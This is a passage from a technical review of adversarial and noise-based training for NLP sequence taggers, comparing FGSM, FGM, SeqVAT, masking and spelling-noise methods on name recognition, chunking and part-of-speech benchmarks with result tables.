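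The added loss also depends on how certain the tagger is. In the example, ‖g‖₁ equals the probability of the wrong answer, 0.279, times the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5. If the clean score were 5 instead of 0.95, the same FGSM step would raise the loss by only 0.003 instead of 0.111. Goodfellow and colleagues identify this as the main difference from L1 weight decay, which adds the same penalty on the absolute weights however confident the model is. Their digit network trained well with FGSM at ε = 0.25. With L1 weight decay on the first layer, a coefficient of 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit.

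Several experiments have tested how much of the effect of adversarial training this formula explains. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) compared training on adversarial examples with training on a gradient penalty and found closely matching results, as the formula predicts. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalised ‖g‖₁ on clean photographs only. Under a strong attack with ε = 4/255 in the maximum norm, its transformer classified 51.58% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56.12% after the best adversarial training. The penalty achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of the best adversarial training, with 60% of the compute used by training with three-step PGD.

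*L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) reports the opposite, that a penalty at the training points alone is ineffective against adversarial examples. Its method penalises the gradients of the network's outputs, rather than those of the loss, at both the original point and an adversarial one. A gradient at one point gives no information about curvature further away, so the penalty account is most reliable when ε is small. None of these experiments involved training a tagger.

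### From training sentences to new ones

Lower sensitivity around the training sentences helps on a new sentence only under certain conditions. The argument has three premises:

1. The new text has hidden vectors close to those of some training text, with no coordinate differing by more than ε.
2. The tagger gives the training text's labels throughout that distance.
3. Those labels are also right for the new text.

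If all three premises hold, the tagger labels the new text correctly. Adversarial training directly targets the second, stability. The other two, that the vectors are close and that the labels still apply, depend mostly on the text and the encoder.

The most favourable case is a swap of near-synonyms, such as replacing "visited" with "toured" in "Mark Watney visited Mars". The labels stay the same, and the two verbs probably have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. If the vectors for "Watney" and "Mars" also stay within ε of their original values, a stable tagger will label them as before.

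The typing error "visitd" also leaves the labels correct, but the vectors may not stay close to the originals. A tagger that looks up whole words may replace the misspelling with a generic vector for unknown words, and one that works with pieces of words may split it in two. The vector for the misspelled word can then move much further than ε, or have no counterpart in the original sentence. The vector for "Mars" may still move only slightly, so the tagger could still label the place name correctly but mislabel the verb. A typing error can also change the correct label, for example by turning "Mars" into "Mary".

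Replacing a familiar name with an unseen one, as in "Priya Raman visited Mars", also leaves the label sequence unchanged. The embeddings of "Priya" and "Raman" may be far from those of any name in the training text. But at a middle layer, their vectors also reflect the verb "visited", which could bring them closer to the vectors of other people who visited places. Adversarial training might encourage this by raising the loss when the tagger relies on the exact embedding of a familiar name, but this is conjecture.

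The argument can fail in a new domain, where the same word may need a different label. In "Mars reported higher profits", "Mars" is a company. If the encoder gives it a vector far from the planet's, stability around the planet's vector is irrelevant. If the vectors are close, that stability is harmful, because it keeps the tagger predicting B-LOC instead of the correct B-ORG.

Words with nearby embeddings can imply opposite labels. In film-review classifiers trained without adversarial perturbations, Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because a pretrained language model places words used in similar sentences close together. After adversarial training, "bad" dropped to 19th place, and the cosine distance between the two words grew from 0.361 to 0.463, compared with 0.377 after training with random perturbations. Moving the vectors apart made it safer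 to assume that the original label still applied near each word. The embeddings had to be trainable for this to happen, so a tagger with a frozen encoder would not get this benefit below the perturbed layer.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, give an example from grammatical error detection, a tagging task in which the model marks each word as correct or incorrect. They made the perturbation interpretable by restricting it to directions that lead towards real words. In a sentence where a learner had written "practise" instead of "play", the strongest direction led from "practise" towards "play". A complete step would have corrected the mistake, making the label "incorrect" false. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) gives the risk of reversing the true label as the reason for limiting ε.

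Stability can also fail to carry over from training text to new text. Miyato and colleagues measured the loss on adversarially perturbed test reviews during training. The loss stayed lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training, but it later began to rise as the model overfitted. They explain that adversarial training uses only labelled training reviews, so the model eventually overfits even the task of resisting perturbations.

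### How far a changed word moves the vectors

Applying the argument to a particular layer requires knowing how far ordinary changes of wording move h there. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) made a related measurement on a 12-layer BERT model trained to classify film reviews. In each of 500 reviews, they replaced single tokens with the nearest alternative in the vocabulary by cosine similarity. They kept the five replacements that moved the embeddings least and measured the Euclidean distance between the original and altered reviews at every layer.

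The average distance grew with depth, except at the last layer, and so did its variance. In a separate test, replacing rare tokens moved the embeddings further than replacing common ones. Conti and colleagues suggest that common words are more likely to have a close substitute. This fits the concern about unseen names, which are usually rare.

In one example, the hidden vector for the word "ashamed" was closest to that word's own token embedding up to layer 9. By layer 11, that embedding was no longer among the five nearest. A perturbation of a late layer is therefore hard to interpret as a change from one word to another.

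These measurements can't be used to set ε. The replacements were deliberately chosen to be mild, and most of them changed punctuation or numbers, so a typing error in a name could have a much larger effect. The distances are Euclidean, so they don't give the largest change in any one coordinate, which is what FGSM limits. Because the study didn't measure how far the vectors could move before the prediction changed, we can't tell whether the replacements stayed within a safe distance. A tagger trained to mark names might also respond differently from a classifier of whole reviews.

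The pattern is different for relative distances. In *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022), Hua, Li and colleagues added random noise with 5% of the original vector's length at various layers of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, and measured the deviation at each later layer as a proportion of the original output. The deviation shrank quickly in the lower layers but became erratic higher up, particularly from layer 14 to 20. An earlier version of the work, *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning* (2021), traced noise of the same relative size through BERT-large. The distances in the film-review model may therefore grow partly because vectors are longer in the deeper layers, although random noise and real replacements may also spread differently.

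Hua and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models less affected by the noise tended to be more accurate. This supports the idea that stability helps, but the comparison covers one task and can't show that stability caused the higher accuracy.

One could test this directly in a tagger by altering development sentences in ways that preserve their labels, measuring the largest change in any coordinate of h for each word at the chosen layer, and counting how many words stay within ε. If few words stay within ε, any gain on altered text probably has another cause.

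### Gradient direction or random noise

On average, random noise changes the loss far less than a gradient step of the same size. Randomly shifting each coordinate in the three-number example by 0.1 or −0.1 gives eight possible combinations. Half of them raise the score and make the word easier to label, and only one matches the FGSM step. The average loss over all eight is 0.332, which is 0.005 above the clean loss, whereas FGSM raises the clean loss by 0.111.

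The gap between FGSM and random-sign shifts widens with the number of dimensions. To first order, a random-sign shift typically changes the loss by about ε‖g‖₂, in either direction, while FGSM always raises it by ε‖g‖₁. If all 768 coordinates of a BERT vector have gradients of equal size, FGSM's effect is about 28 times as large. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) found that random shifts of word embeddings at test time hardly ever fooled a classifier, even when they were larger than the trained adversarial shifts.

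Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether random noise could replace FGSM in training digit classifiers, and found that it gave almost no protection against FGSM examples. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of these examples, and one trained with FGSM misclassified 17.9%. The error rate was 86.2% after training with a random shift of ε or −ε at every pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε.

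The experiments on text measured ordinary test performance instead. Miyato and colleagues (2016) and Sato and colleagues (2018) both compared random and FGM perturbations of word embeddings. The first three rows of the table give error rates in per cent, where lower is better. The last row gives F0.5, a version of F1 that puts more weight on precision, where higher is better.

| Task | No perturbation | Random | FGM |
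|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2016) | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.21 |
| Encyclopedia topics (2016) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews (2018) | 7.05 | 6.74 | 6.12 |
| Grammatical errors (2018) | 39.21 | 39.90 | 42.28 |

The last row is the most relevant because it comes from a sequence tagger, a bidirectional LSTM with a softmax output. Random noise produced less than a quarter of FGM's gain of 3.07 points. However, Sato and colleagues report only one score per method, and the two perturbations may not have been equally large. They limited the FGM perturbation to a length of 5 for the whole sentence, but describe the random one as a vector of length 1 for each word. Taken literally, this makes the two equal only in a sentence of 25 words, and the random perturbation is smaller in shorter sentences.

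Restricting the gradient step to the directions of real words left the tagger's score almost unchanged, at 42.26, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on being able to move towards points that correspond to no word. Random directions towards real words were not enough, at least on film reviews, where choosing at random among each word's ten nearest neighbours gave an error of 6.69%, hardly better than unrestricted noise.

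### When random noise works as well

Random noise does much better when the training objective compares the model's clean and noisy outputs. In the three-number example, the random shifts change the score by zero on average, but the average squared change is ε² times the sum of the squared weights, or 0.0525. Penalising this squared change directly reduces the model's sensitivity. Training on noisy vectors with the correct labels has a weaker effect, because the first-order changes in the loss average to zero and only its curvature contributes.

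*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) uses this approach in R3F, which adds normal or uniform noise to the embeddings and penalises the difference between the clean and noisy output probabilities. The earlier method SMART has a similar penalty but uses gradient steps to search for the most damaging shift. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the gradient.

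With RoBERTa-large, the best R3F and SMART runs had the same accuracy, 91.1%, on a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, R3F scored 71.2, SMART 70.6, and FreeLB, the embedding-level method of Zhu and colleagues, 71.1. The SMART and FreeLB scores came from their own papers, but Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART on three tasks with ten random seeds, and R3F had the higher median and maximum on all three. They estimate that a training step takes four forward passes with R3F, compared with three for ordinary training and six for SMART with a single gradient step.

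Hua and colleagues tested the noise and the penalty separately. Their method, layer-wise noise stability regularization, penalises the squared change that noise causes in every layer above the one where it is added. One version uses ordinary Gaussian noise. The other shifts a word's vector by a random mix of the directions to its ten nearest neighbours, which keeps the shifted vector closer to those of real words. The table gives averages over 25 random seeds with BERT-large. RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, is scored by accuracy. CoLA is scored by a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100.

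| Training | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.13 | 60.54 |
| Ordinary, one more epoch | 70.69 | 60.69 |
| Gaussian noise only | 70.62 | 60.18 |
| Neighbour noise only | 73.14 | 61.62 |
| FreeLB | 71.87 | 63.42 |
| SMART | 72.23 | 63.16 |
| Gaussian noise with penalty | 73.31 | 63.35 |
| Neighbour noise with penalty | 74.33 | 63.44 |

Gaussian noise alone was no better than an extra epoch of training. With the penalty, it beat both gradient-based methods on RTE and matched them on CoLA, where the differences between the last four rows are small enough to be chance. The noise-only runs may have perturbed a different layer, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. With RoBERTa-large, however, Gaussian noise with the penalty scored 81.48 on RTE, below FreeLB's 82.85, and neighbour noise with the penalty about matched FreeLB at 82.92.

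These results suggest another comparison for taggers, in addition to replacing the gradient's signs with random ones. A developer could add random noise to h and penalise the difference between the clean and noisy label scores. If that raises F1 as much as FGSM does, the benefit comes from reducing sensitivity in general, and searching for the most damaging direction is unnecessary.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

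The image and text experiments disagree about noise partly because they measure different things. Average generalisation is performance on the text a tagger is likely to receive, while worst-case robustness is performance on the most damaging change within a stated limit. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 equally likely misspellings and the tagger mislabels one of them. Its average accuracy on them is 99.9%, but an attacker who can choose the misspelling will always succeed.

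Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise within ε. A tagger whose loss stays low under the worst shift in that range therefore also has a low average loss. But the bound can be far above the average, as it is in the three-number example.

In the experiments on grammatical errors and film reviews, adversarial perturbations of embeddings improved scores on unaltered text more than random ones did. Hua and colleagues object that adversarial training concentrates on a direction that real text barely contains, and they cite earlier work that found robustness to natural noise and robustness to adversarial noise to be fundamentally in conflict. The experiments show that this conflict is not inevitable.

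Success against one kind of change doesn't guarantee success against another. Serban and colleagues describe covariate shift, a change in the inputs that should not affect the correct answers, such as brighter photographs. Some researchers consider adversarial examples a form of covariate shift, yet common techniques for handling it don't protect against them. Similarly, a tagger that resists gradient attacks on h may fail on medical reports. It may also cope well with ordinary typing errors but fail when someone chooses the errors deliberately.

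## Results for taggers on ordinary held-out test sets

A search of work on name recognition, multiword expressions (phrases such as "by and large" that behave like one word) and span detection found no sequence tagger trained with FGSM on its encoder's hidden representations. It also found no controlled comparison between perturbing hidden layers and perturbing embeddings in the same tagger. The search did not cover chunking, slot filling or aspect extraction, so an example may exist there.

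Parts of this method have been studied separately. Rohanian and colleagues trained with FGSM on a hidden layer, but their network classifies patients. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) adds a sign step to an encoder's output and decodes the result back into words, but it does this to fool a text classifier, not to train a tagger. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020) gives a sign step for models that predict whole structures, such as label sequences, but applies it to the word vectors. It also divides the signs by their Euclidean length, so each of the n coordinates moves by ε/√n instead of ε.

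The evidence on taggers is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments with normalised gradients, nearly always applied to the embeddings, and most of it dates from 2017 to 2020. The scores are out of date because pretrained transformers have replaced most of the encoders used, but the difference between the same tagger's scores with and without the perturbation is still informative.

### A name tagger perturbed above the embeddings

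*ASTRAL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) is the closest match. It trains a name tagger with perturbations at two hidden layers. The tagger passes word vectors through a convolutional module, which mixes each word with its neighbours, then through a bidirectional LSTM, a second convolutional module and a CRF. The program shifts the outputs of both convolutional modules at once. The output layer computes label scores directly from the second module's output, so it is the only layer that trains on the vectors shifted there.

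The step is neither FGSM nor ordinary FGM. If X is the hidden representation and g the gradient of the loss there, the shift is

r = ε · X ⊗ g / ‖g‖₂

where ⊗ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Wang and colleagues included X so that the shift would grow with the activations and they could perturb several layers together.

To first order, the formula as printed changes the loss by (ε / ‖g‖₂) · Σ Xᵢgᵢ². Each term in the sum has the sign of Xᵢ, so coordinates with negative values move in the direction that lowers the loss. In the three-number example with ε = 1, the shift is (−0.218, −0.175, −0.022), which raises the score from 0.95 to 1.07 and makes the word easier to label. Using the absolute value of X would fix this, and the program may do so. If it doesn't, part of the gain below comes from shifts that are not adversarial.

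| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and CRF | 92.92 | 88.77 |
| With convolutional modules | 93.04 | 89.02 |
| With perturbation | 93.18 | 89.23 |
| With both | 93.32 | 89.44 |

The cleanest comparisons are in the second and fourth rows, where the gains were 0.28 points on news and 0.42 points on the more varied OntoNotes text. The tagger in the third row has no convolutional modules, but Wang and colleagues name only the outputs of those modules as targets for perturbation, so it is unclear what the program perturbed. On WNUT-17, where the training text comes from Twitter and the test text from other sites, adding the perturbation to the convolutional tagger raised F1 from 49.38 to 49.72.

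Each score is a single number with no measure of variation. F1 is also computed over words instead of entity spans, so "Mark Watney" counts twice, and the scores can't be compared with span F1 from other studies. Most importantly, the experiment doesn't include a tagger with only the embeddings perturbed. The results suggest that a tagger can benefit from a method that perturbs hidden layers, but they don't show whether perturbing those layers works better than perturbing the embeddings.

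Wang and colleagues also found that the training loss fell faster with the perturbation, especially in the first 30 epochs, although both versions ended near 0.06. The faster fall is unusual because a regulariser normally makes the training text harder to fit. One possible reason is that the program adds the clean and perturbed losses without halving the sum, which can nearly double the size of each update under plain gradient descent.

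### Parts of speech in 27 languages

The broadest evidence comes from Yasunaga and colleagues, who applied FGM to the word and character embeddings of a bidirectional LSTM with a CRF. On the Penn Treebank's newspaper text, accuracy rose from 97.54% to 97.58%, which is about 50 more correct labels in a test set of 129,654 words.

They then trained taggers for 27 languages from the Universal Dependencies collection, and the perturbation helped in every one. The average gain was about 0.23 points, ranging from 0.04 in Italian to 0.86 in Finnish. If the method made no difference and each language were an independent coin toss, the chance of improvement in all 27 would be about 1 in 134 million. Something in the training recipe clearly helps, but this result doesn't establish that the direction of the perturbation is responsible.

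Yasunaga and colleagues emphasise languages with little training data. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.35 points in the six languages with fewer than 60,000 training words, compared with 0.20 in the other 21. But taggers for those six also make more errors, which leaves more room for improvement. Errors fell by about 4% in the six languages and 5.6% in the rest. Greek, one of the six, gained only 0.06 points.

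The learning curves for Romanian show that the perturbation delayed overfitting even in a tagger that already used dropout. The ordinary tagger's loss on development text began to rise after 1,000 updates. With the perturbation, the loss kept falling until about 2,500 updates and ended 0.4 lower.

According to the abstract, accuracy is also higher on rare and unseen words. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for words grouped by how often they occur in the training text, using the median of three runs.

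| Occurrences in training | English test words | Change | French test words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,240 | −0.24 | 356 | +0.28 |
| 1 to 10 | 7,687 | +0.16 | 839 | +0.83 |
| 10 to 100 | 20,908 | +0.07 | 1,492 | 0.00 |
| More than 100 | 97,819 | +0.04 | 4,523 | +0.07 |

Accuracy on unseen words fell in English, and in French only one more unseen word was labeled correctly. Yasunaga and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they saw no meaningful improvement on unseen words. Rare words improved more, but the gain is only about 12 more correct labels in English and 7 in French. Most of the net gain in English comes from common words because there are so many of them.

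Tagging did improve on the neighbours of unseen words, by 0.30 points in English and 0.29 in French. This fits the earlier account of stability, in which an unknown word disturbs the vectors around it and the tagger has learned to tolerate disturbances. The French gain again amounts to only two words, and the English gain to about 19.

Small gains per word add up over a sentence. The share of sentences with every label correct rose from 59.08% to 59.61% in English and from 52.35% to 53.36% in French. The better labels also helped parsers, which work out a sentence's grammatical structure. Two English parsers identified the correct head for only 0.04 and 0.05 percentage points more words, while the French parser gained 0.16 points. Perfect part-of-speech labels would have given the French parser a gain of 0.20 points.

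### Phrases, names and small training sets

The same tagger also improved at chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases such as noun phrases, and at name recognition. F1 rose from 95.18 to 95.25 in chunking and from 91.22 to 91.56 in name recognition on CoNLL-2003. Yasunaga and colleagues attribute the larger gains on these tasks to the greater room for improvement. That may explain the gain in name recognition, but the chunking gain of 0.07 is only about 1.5% of the remaining error, a smaller share than in English part-of-speech tagging.

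Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also tested whether perturbation helps most when data are scarce, in *Dual Adversarial Neural Transfer for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*. Their full system, DATNet, transfers knowledge from English news to Spanish, Dutch or Twitter text. It combines FGM on the word and character embeddings with a classifier whose reversed gradient makes the source and target text harder to tell apart. They also added FGM alone to the basic tagger, an LSTM with a CRF, and varied the number of training sentences. The table shows how much FGM alone changed F1.

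| Training sentences | Spanish news | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.30 | +0.54 |
| 50 | −1.17 | +2.80 |
| 100 | +2.11 | +0.44 |
| 200 | +1.17 | +0.12 |
| 500 | +2.02 | +3.90 |
| 1,000 | +1.22 | +4.70 |

With only 10 or 50 Spanish training sentences, the perturbation lowered F1, so its benefit does not grow as the data shrink. This may be because a tagger that has learned so little is a poor guide to which shifts are worth resisting. Training on English as well helped far more, raising F1 from 21.53 to 39.72 with 10 Spanish sentences in the version that shares the whole LSTM. The scores depend on which sentences were in each small sample, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how much they vary.

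With the complete training sets, FGM raised F1 from 85.35 to 86.12 in Spanish and from 44.37 to 47.41 on Twitter. The scores without FGM are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31. The same table reports the best run for the full DATNet systems, so the FGM scores may also be from best runs. Compared with the best runs without FGM, 85.53 and 44.96, the gains would still be large, at 0.59 and 2.45 points.

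Karimi and colleagues applied FGM to BERT's input embeddings for aspect extraction. The F1 changes listed earlier for each perturbation size are weak evidence of how much this helps, because the test sets are small and picking the best size after seeing the scores would exaggerate the benefit.

### Comparing whole label sequences

Virtual adversarial training, the variant that can also learn from unlabelled text, looks for the shift that most changes the model's predictions. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes, where p and q are an outcome's probabilities before and after the shift. The divergence is zero if the probabilities do not change.

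For a softmax tagger, the program can compute one divergence per word and add them up. For a CRF, it has to compare whole label sequences. With nine labels and twenty words, there are about 10¹⁹ sequences. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *SeqVAT*, therefore work with only the most probable ones:

1. Run the tagger on the clean sentence and find the k most probable label sequences.
2. Record their probabilities and put everything left over into one extra category, which gives k + 1 numbers.
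3. Find the direction in which a small change to the embeddings alters these numbers most, and scale the shift to a fixed Euclidean length. This takes a second-order approximation, because the divergence is at its minimum for a zero shift and its gradient there is zero.
4. Run the tagger on the shifted embeddings and compute the new probabilities of the same k sequences and of the remainder.
5. Add the divergence between the two sets of numbers to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.6. For an unlabelled sentence, the divergence is the whole loss.

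Suppose k is 3 and the three best labellings of "Mark Watney visited Mars" have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, leaving 0.1 for all the others. If the shift changes these to 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.093. Moving probability among the other labellings does not change the divergence.

Chen and colleagues regard the full distribution as impossible to compute, but the divergence itself doesn't require listing every sequence. The shift changes the label scores from P to P′ and leaves the transition scores alone, so the transitions cancel out:

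KL = log Z′ − log Z + Σᵢ Σₖ p(yᵢ = k | X) · [P(i, k) − P′(i, k)]

Here Z and Z′ are the sums over all sequences before and after the shift. Dynamic programming gives both sums and the marginal probabilities. An exact version would remove the need to choose k, whose best value varied between data sets in the SeqVAT experiments. Whether it would also label text more accurately is an open question.

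The next table gives F1 for a tagger with a convolutional layer for spelling, two LSTM layers and a CRF. All the adversarial methods perturb word and character embeddings. Cross-view training, included for comparison, trains the model to make the same prediction from part of a sentence as from all of it.

| Training | Chunking | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.18 | 91.20 |
| FGM | 95.30 | 91.63 |
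| Virtual, word by word | 95.21 | 91.55 |
| SeqVAT | 95.45 | 91.76 |
| Virtual, word by word, with unlabelled text | 96.12 | 91.70 |
| Cross-view, with unlabelled text | 96.19 | 92.08 |
| SeqVAT, with unlabelled text | 96.34 | 92.27 |

Without unlabelled text, SeqVAT beats FGM by only 0.15 and 0.13 points. Adding unlabelled text, about twenty times as much as the labelled training set, improves its scores far more. The CRF contributes as much as any of the perturbations. Removing it from the ordinary tagger lowers F1 to 94.68 for chunking and 90.59 for named-entity recognition.

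The same study tests slot filling on an in-house collection of spoken requests in six subject areas. FGM raised F1 by 0.14 to 0.99 points, and SeqVAT by 0.19 to 1.12. Both helped most with requests about sport, the area with the smallest training set. SeqVAT beat FGM by 0.35 points on news and by at most 0.14 in the other areas, except cooking, where FGM did slightly better. Chen and colleagues report that SeqVAT's improvements are statistically significant but give no standard deviations.

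### Masking words as well as shifting them

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhance Robustness of Sequence Labelling with Masked Adversarial Training*, start from the problem of words with distant embeddings. In their example, "I went to Massachusetts by car", a tagger trained with small shifts will probably cope if "Connecticut" replaces "Massachusetts", because the two states' embeddings are close. If the replacement is "Kiyomizu-Dera", a temple in Kyoto, the embedding may be far away or missing. A reader can still tell from "went to" that the word is a place, and masking is meant to teach the tagger to use such clues.

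For each batch, the program computes FGM shifts for the word and character embeddings of every sentence. It then picks 6% of the sentences at random and one word in each. It replaces the word with a mask symbol nine times out of ten, and otherwise with a different word, with moderately similar words the most likely. It adds the shifts to the embeddings of the altered sentences, computes the loss from the original labels, and adds 0.6 times this loss to the clean loss.

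The ablation separates the two ingredients and gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Training | Names | Chunking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.20 ± 0.08 | 95.18 ± 0.03 |
| Masking only | 91.35 ± 0.06 | 95.24 ± 0.01 |
| FGM only | 91.63 ± 0.07 | 95.30 ± 0.06 |
| Both, random replacement | 92.04 ± 0.10 | 95.42 ± 0.02 |
| Both, similar replacement | 92.12 ± 0.07 | 95.47 ± 0.03 |

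Masking and FGM together gain 0.92 points for names, much more than the 0.58 sum of their separate gains. The choice of replacement word matters less. In each pass through the data, only 6 sentences in 1,000 receive a replacement instead of a mask, and the difference of 0.08 for names is about one standard deviation.

FGM also improved results with a stronger encoder. When the tagger also received vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model from 2018, FGM on the ordinary embeddings raised F1 from 92.40 to 92.75 for names and from 96.52 to 96.63 for chunking. Masking brought the scores to 92.98 and 96.94. The program left the ELMo vectors unperturbed.

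On unseen words, FGM raised per-word F1 from 94.29 to 94.73 for names and from 95.67 to 96.45 for chunks, and masking raised it to 95.12 and 96.86. Yasunaga and colleagues, by contrast, found a fall for unseen English words. The tasks differ, and neither study reports the variation for these subsets, so the effect of embedding-level FGM on unseen words remains unsettled.

In one test sentence, "Radio Romania" is an organisation, but "Romania" is always a location in the training text. The ordinary tagger and the tagger trained with FGM alone both label it as a location. With masking, the probability of the correct labels rises above 0.8 during training. As with "Mars" the company, stability around the familiar vector doesn't help, and only the neighbouring words can correct the label.

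### Biomedical names in 2025

The most recent experiments use a pretrained transformer. In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, to find chemicals, diseases and genes. They compared four ways of perturbing the word embeddings: FGM, PGD with normalised gradients, FreeLB and SMART. To save time, they also tried applying each method to a random half of the batches and training normally on the rest. The table gives F1 for FGM.

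| Data set | Ordinary | FGM, every batch | FGM, half the batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5-chem (chemicals) | 93.33 | 93.61 | 93.64 |
| BC5-disease | 85.62 | 85.96 | 85.93 |
| BC2GM (genes) | 84.52 | 84.82 | 84.82 |
| NCBI-disease | 87.82 | 88.67 | 88.79 |

Perturbing half the batches worked as well as perturbing all of them. The number of gradient steps also made no visible difference. Averaged over the four data sets, one-step FGM applied to every batch gained 0.44 points, PGD 0.43, FreeLB 0.42 and SMART 0.35. This is weak evidence that FGSM could also help, since it takes a single step too, though it moves the coordinates in different proportions than FGM does.

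A weak baseline probably inflates the gain of 0.85 on NCBI-disease. On the other three data sets, PubMedBERT with ordinary training beat all six other pretrained models. On NCBI-disease it came behind three of them, and the best, BioBERT, scored 89.13 without any perturbation, more than PubMedBERT reached with any method. All the methods are compared with the same baseline score on each data set, so one unlucky baseline run would inflate every gain on that data set. Chen and colleagues don't report variation between runs. They also give inconsistent scores for FGM on a data set of relations between chemicals and proteins, 80.27 in one table and 79.21 in another.

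The compute estimates come from counting passes through the network, not from timing the training. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an ordinary update takes 3 units and an update with FGM takes 6. Using FGM on half the batches takes 4.5 units on average, 25% less than using it on every batch. The advertised saving of up to 50% is a limit that multi-step methods approach as the number of steps grows. With three steps, perturbing only half the batches reduces the average from 12 units to 7.5, or by 37.5%.

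A hidden-layer version could save compute in both ways. By the estimate given earlier, perturbing a 12-layer transformer after layer 8 takes about 4 units of compute per update, and doing so in half the batches would take about 3.5 on average. It is unknown whether the gain in F1 would remain.

### Are the gains larger than the variation between seeds?

The masking study by Chen and colleagues has the best statistics on embedding-level FGM. Its five-seed results give a rough 95% interval for the gain from FGM of 0.32 to 0.54 points for names and 0.05 to 0.19 for chunking. These results agree fairly well with those of a separate team, Yasunaga and colleagues, who found gains of 0.34 and 0.07 on the same two data sets with a similar tagger. The SeqVAT paper is not a third confirmation, because it comes from the same team as the masking study and reports the same scores as that study for both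 ordinary and FGM training.

Yasunaga and colleagues report that their gains are significant at the 5% level, but three runs per tagger give only a rough estimate of the variation. The agreement across 27 languages is more convincing than any individual test.

The hidden-layer result is weaker. If Wang and colleagues' scores vary between seeds about as much as those in the masking study, with a standard deviation near 0.08, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Their gain of 0.28 on CoNLL-2003 would then be unlikely to be pure chance. But the 0.08 figure comes from a different tagger and a different way of calculating F1.

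Runs with different seeds are all scored on the same test sentences, so a gain of 0.4 on CoNLL-2003 can be stable across seeds and still be larger or smaller on another sample of news.

Even a reliable gain may not come from the adversarial direction, since adversarial training also gives the tagger a second pass over each sentence. The masking study provides a partial check through its masking-only version, which leaves 94% of the sentences unaltered. That version gained 0.15 points for names, compared with 0.43 for FGM, and 0.06 for chunking, compared with 0.12. If it computes the second loss on every sentence, as the full method does, most of its extra passes involve no shift. The second pass and the occasional mask could then account for about a third of FGM's gain in name recognition and half in chunking.

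## Results on noisy, attacked and out-of-domain text

Perturbing a tagger's vectors usually adds a few tenths of a point on ordinary test sets. There is far more room for improvement on noisy, attacked or out-of-domain text, where a tagger can lose 10 to 30 points of F1. But there is also a stronger alternative to the gradient step here, because a developer who expects misspelled text can misspell some of the training text without computing gradients for the perturbation.

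Which approach works better depends on how the text differs from the training data. Spelling and recognition errors accidentally alter individual words. Substitutions and rewordings are deliberate changes that keep the meaning, sometimes made to fool the model. Text from a new domain has a different subject or source. For all three kinds of shift, as for ordinary test sets, the evidence comes from related methods.

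### Spelling and recognition errors

Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, trained name taggers on a mixture of clean text and text with artificial spelling errors. Their program may insert a random letter before, between or after the letters of a word, delete a letter or replace one with another, so "Watney" might become "Wattney", "Watny" or "Wadney". The three kinds of error are equally likely, and the noise level was 10%. The altered word keeps its label, and the losses on clean and noisy text have equal weight.

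The test errors were different. One set imitated the mistakes of a real optical character recognition (OCR) program, which turns scanned pages into text, and two others used collections of known misspellings. The table gives span F1 on the English CoNLL-2003 test set for an LSTM-CRF with four kinds of fixed, pretrained word vectors as input. FLAIR and ELMo vectors come from pretrained language models, while GloVe is a set of ordinary word embeddings.

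| Word vectors | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, noise training | OCR errors, ordinary training | OCR errors, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR and GloVe | 92.05 | 92.56 | 76.44 | 84.79 |
| BERT | 90.91 | 90.84 | 68.23 | 79.34 |
| ELMo | 92.16 | 91.85 | 72.90 | 84.09 |
| GloVe and characters | 90.26 | 90.83 | 71.15 | 81.09 |

Noise training recovered between 49% and 58% of the performance each tagger lost to OCR errors. The largest gain was in German, where F1 on one set of misspellings rose from 54.86 to 75.66. For two of the four English taggers, F1 on clean text also rose by more than half a point, at least as much as embedding-level FGM gained on the same benchmark.

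The artificial errors don't have to match the real ones closely. Training on errors that followed actual OCR frequencies was at best slightly better than training on uniform errors. Correcting the text with a spell checker first gave no benefit and lowered accuracy on clean text.

Namysl and colleagues also tried using the noisy copy only to keep the tagger's output stable. This version computes the ordinary loss on the clean sentence and adds the KL divergence between the label probabilities for the clean and noisy copies. It did slightly worse on OCR errors in seven of the eight English and German comparisons. The team did not test a gradient step, partly because it is hard to tell how shifting an embedding changes the meaning of the text.

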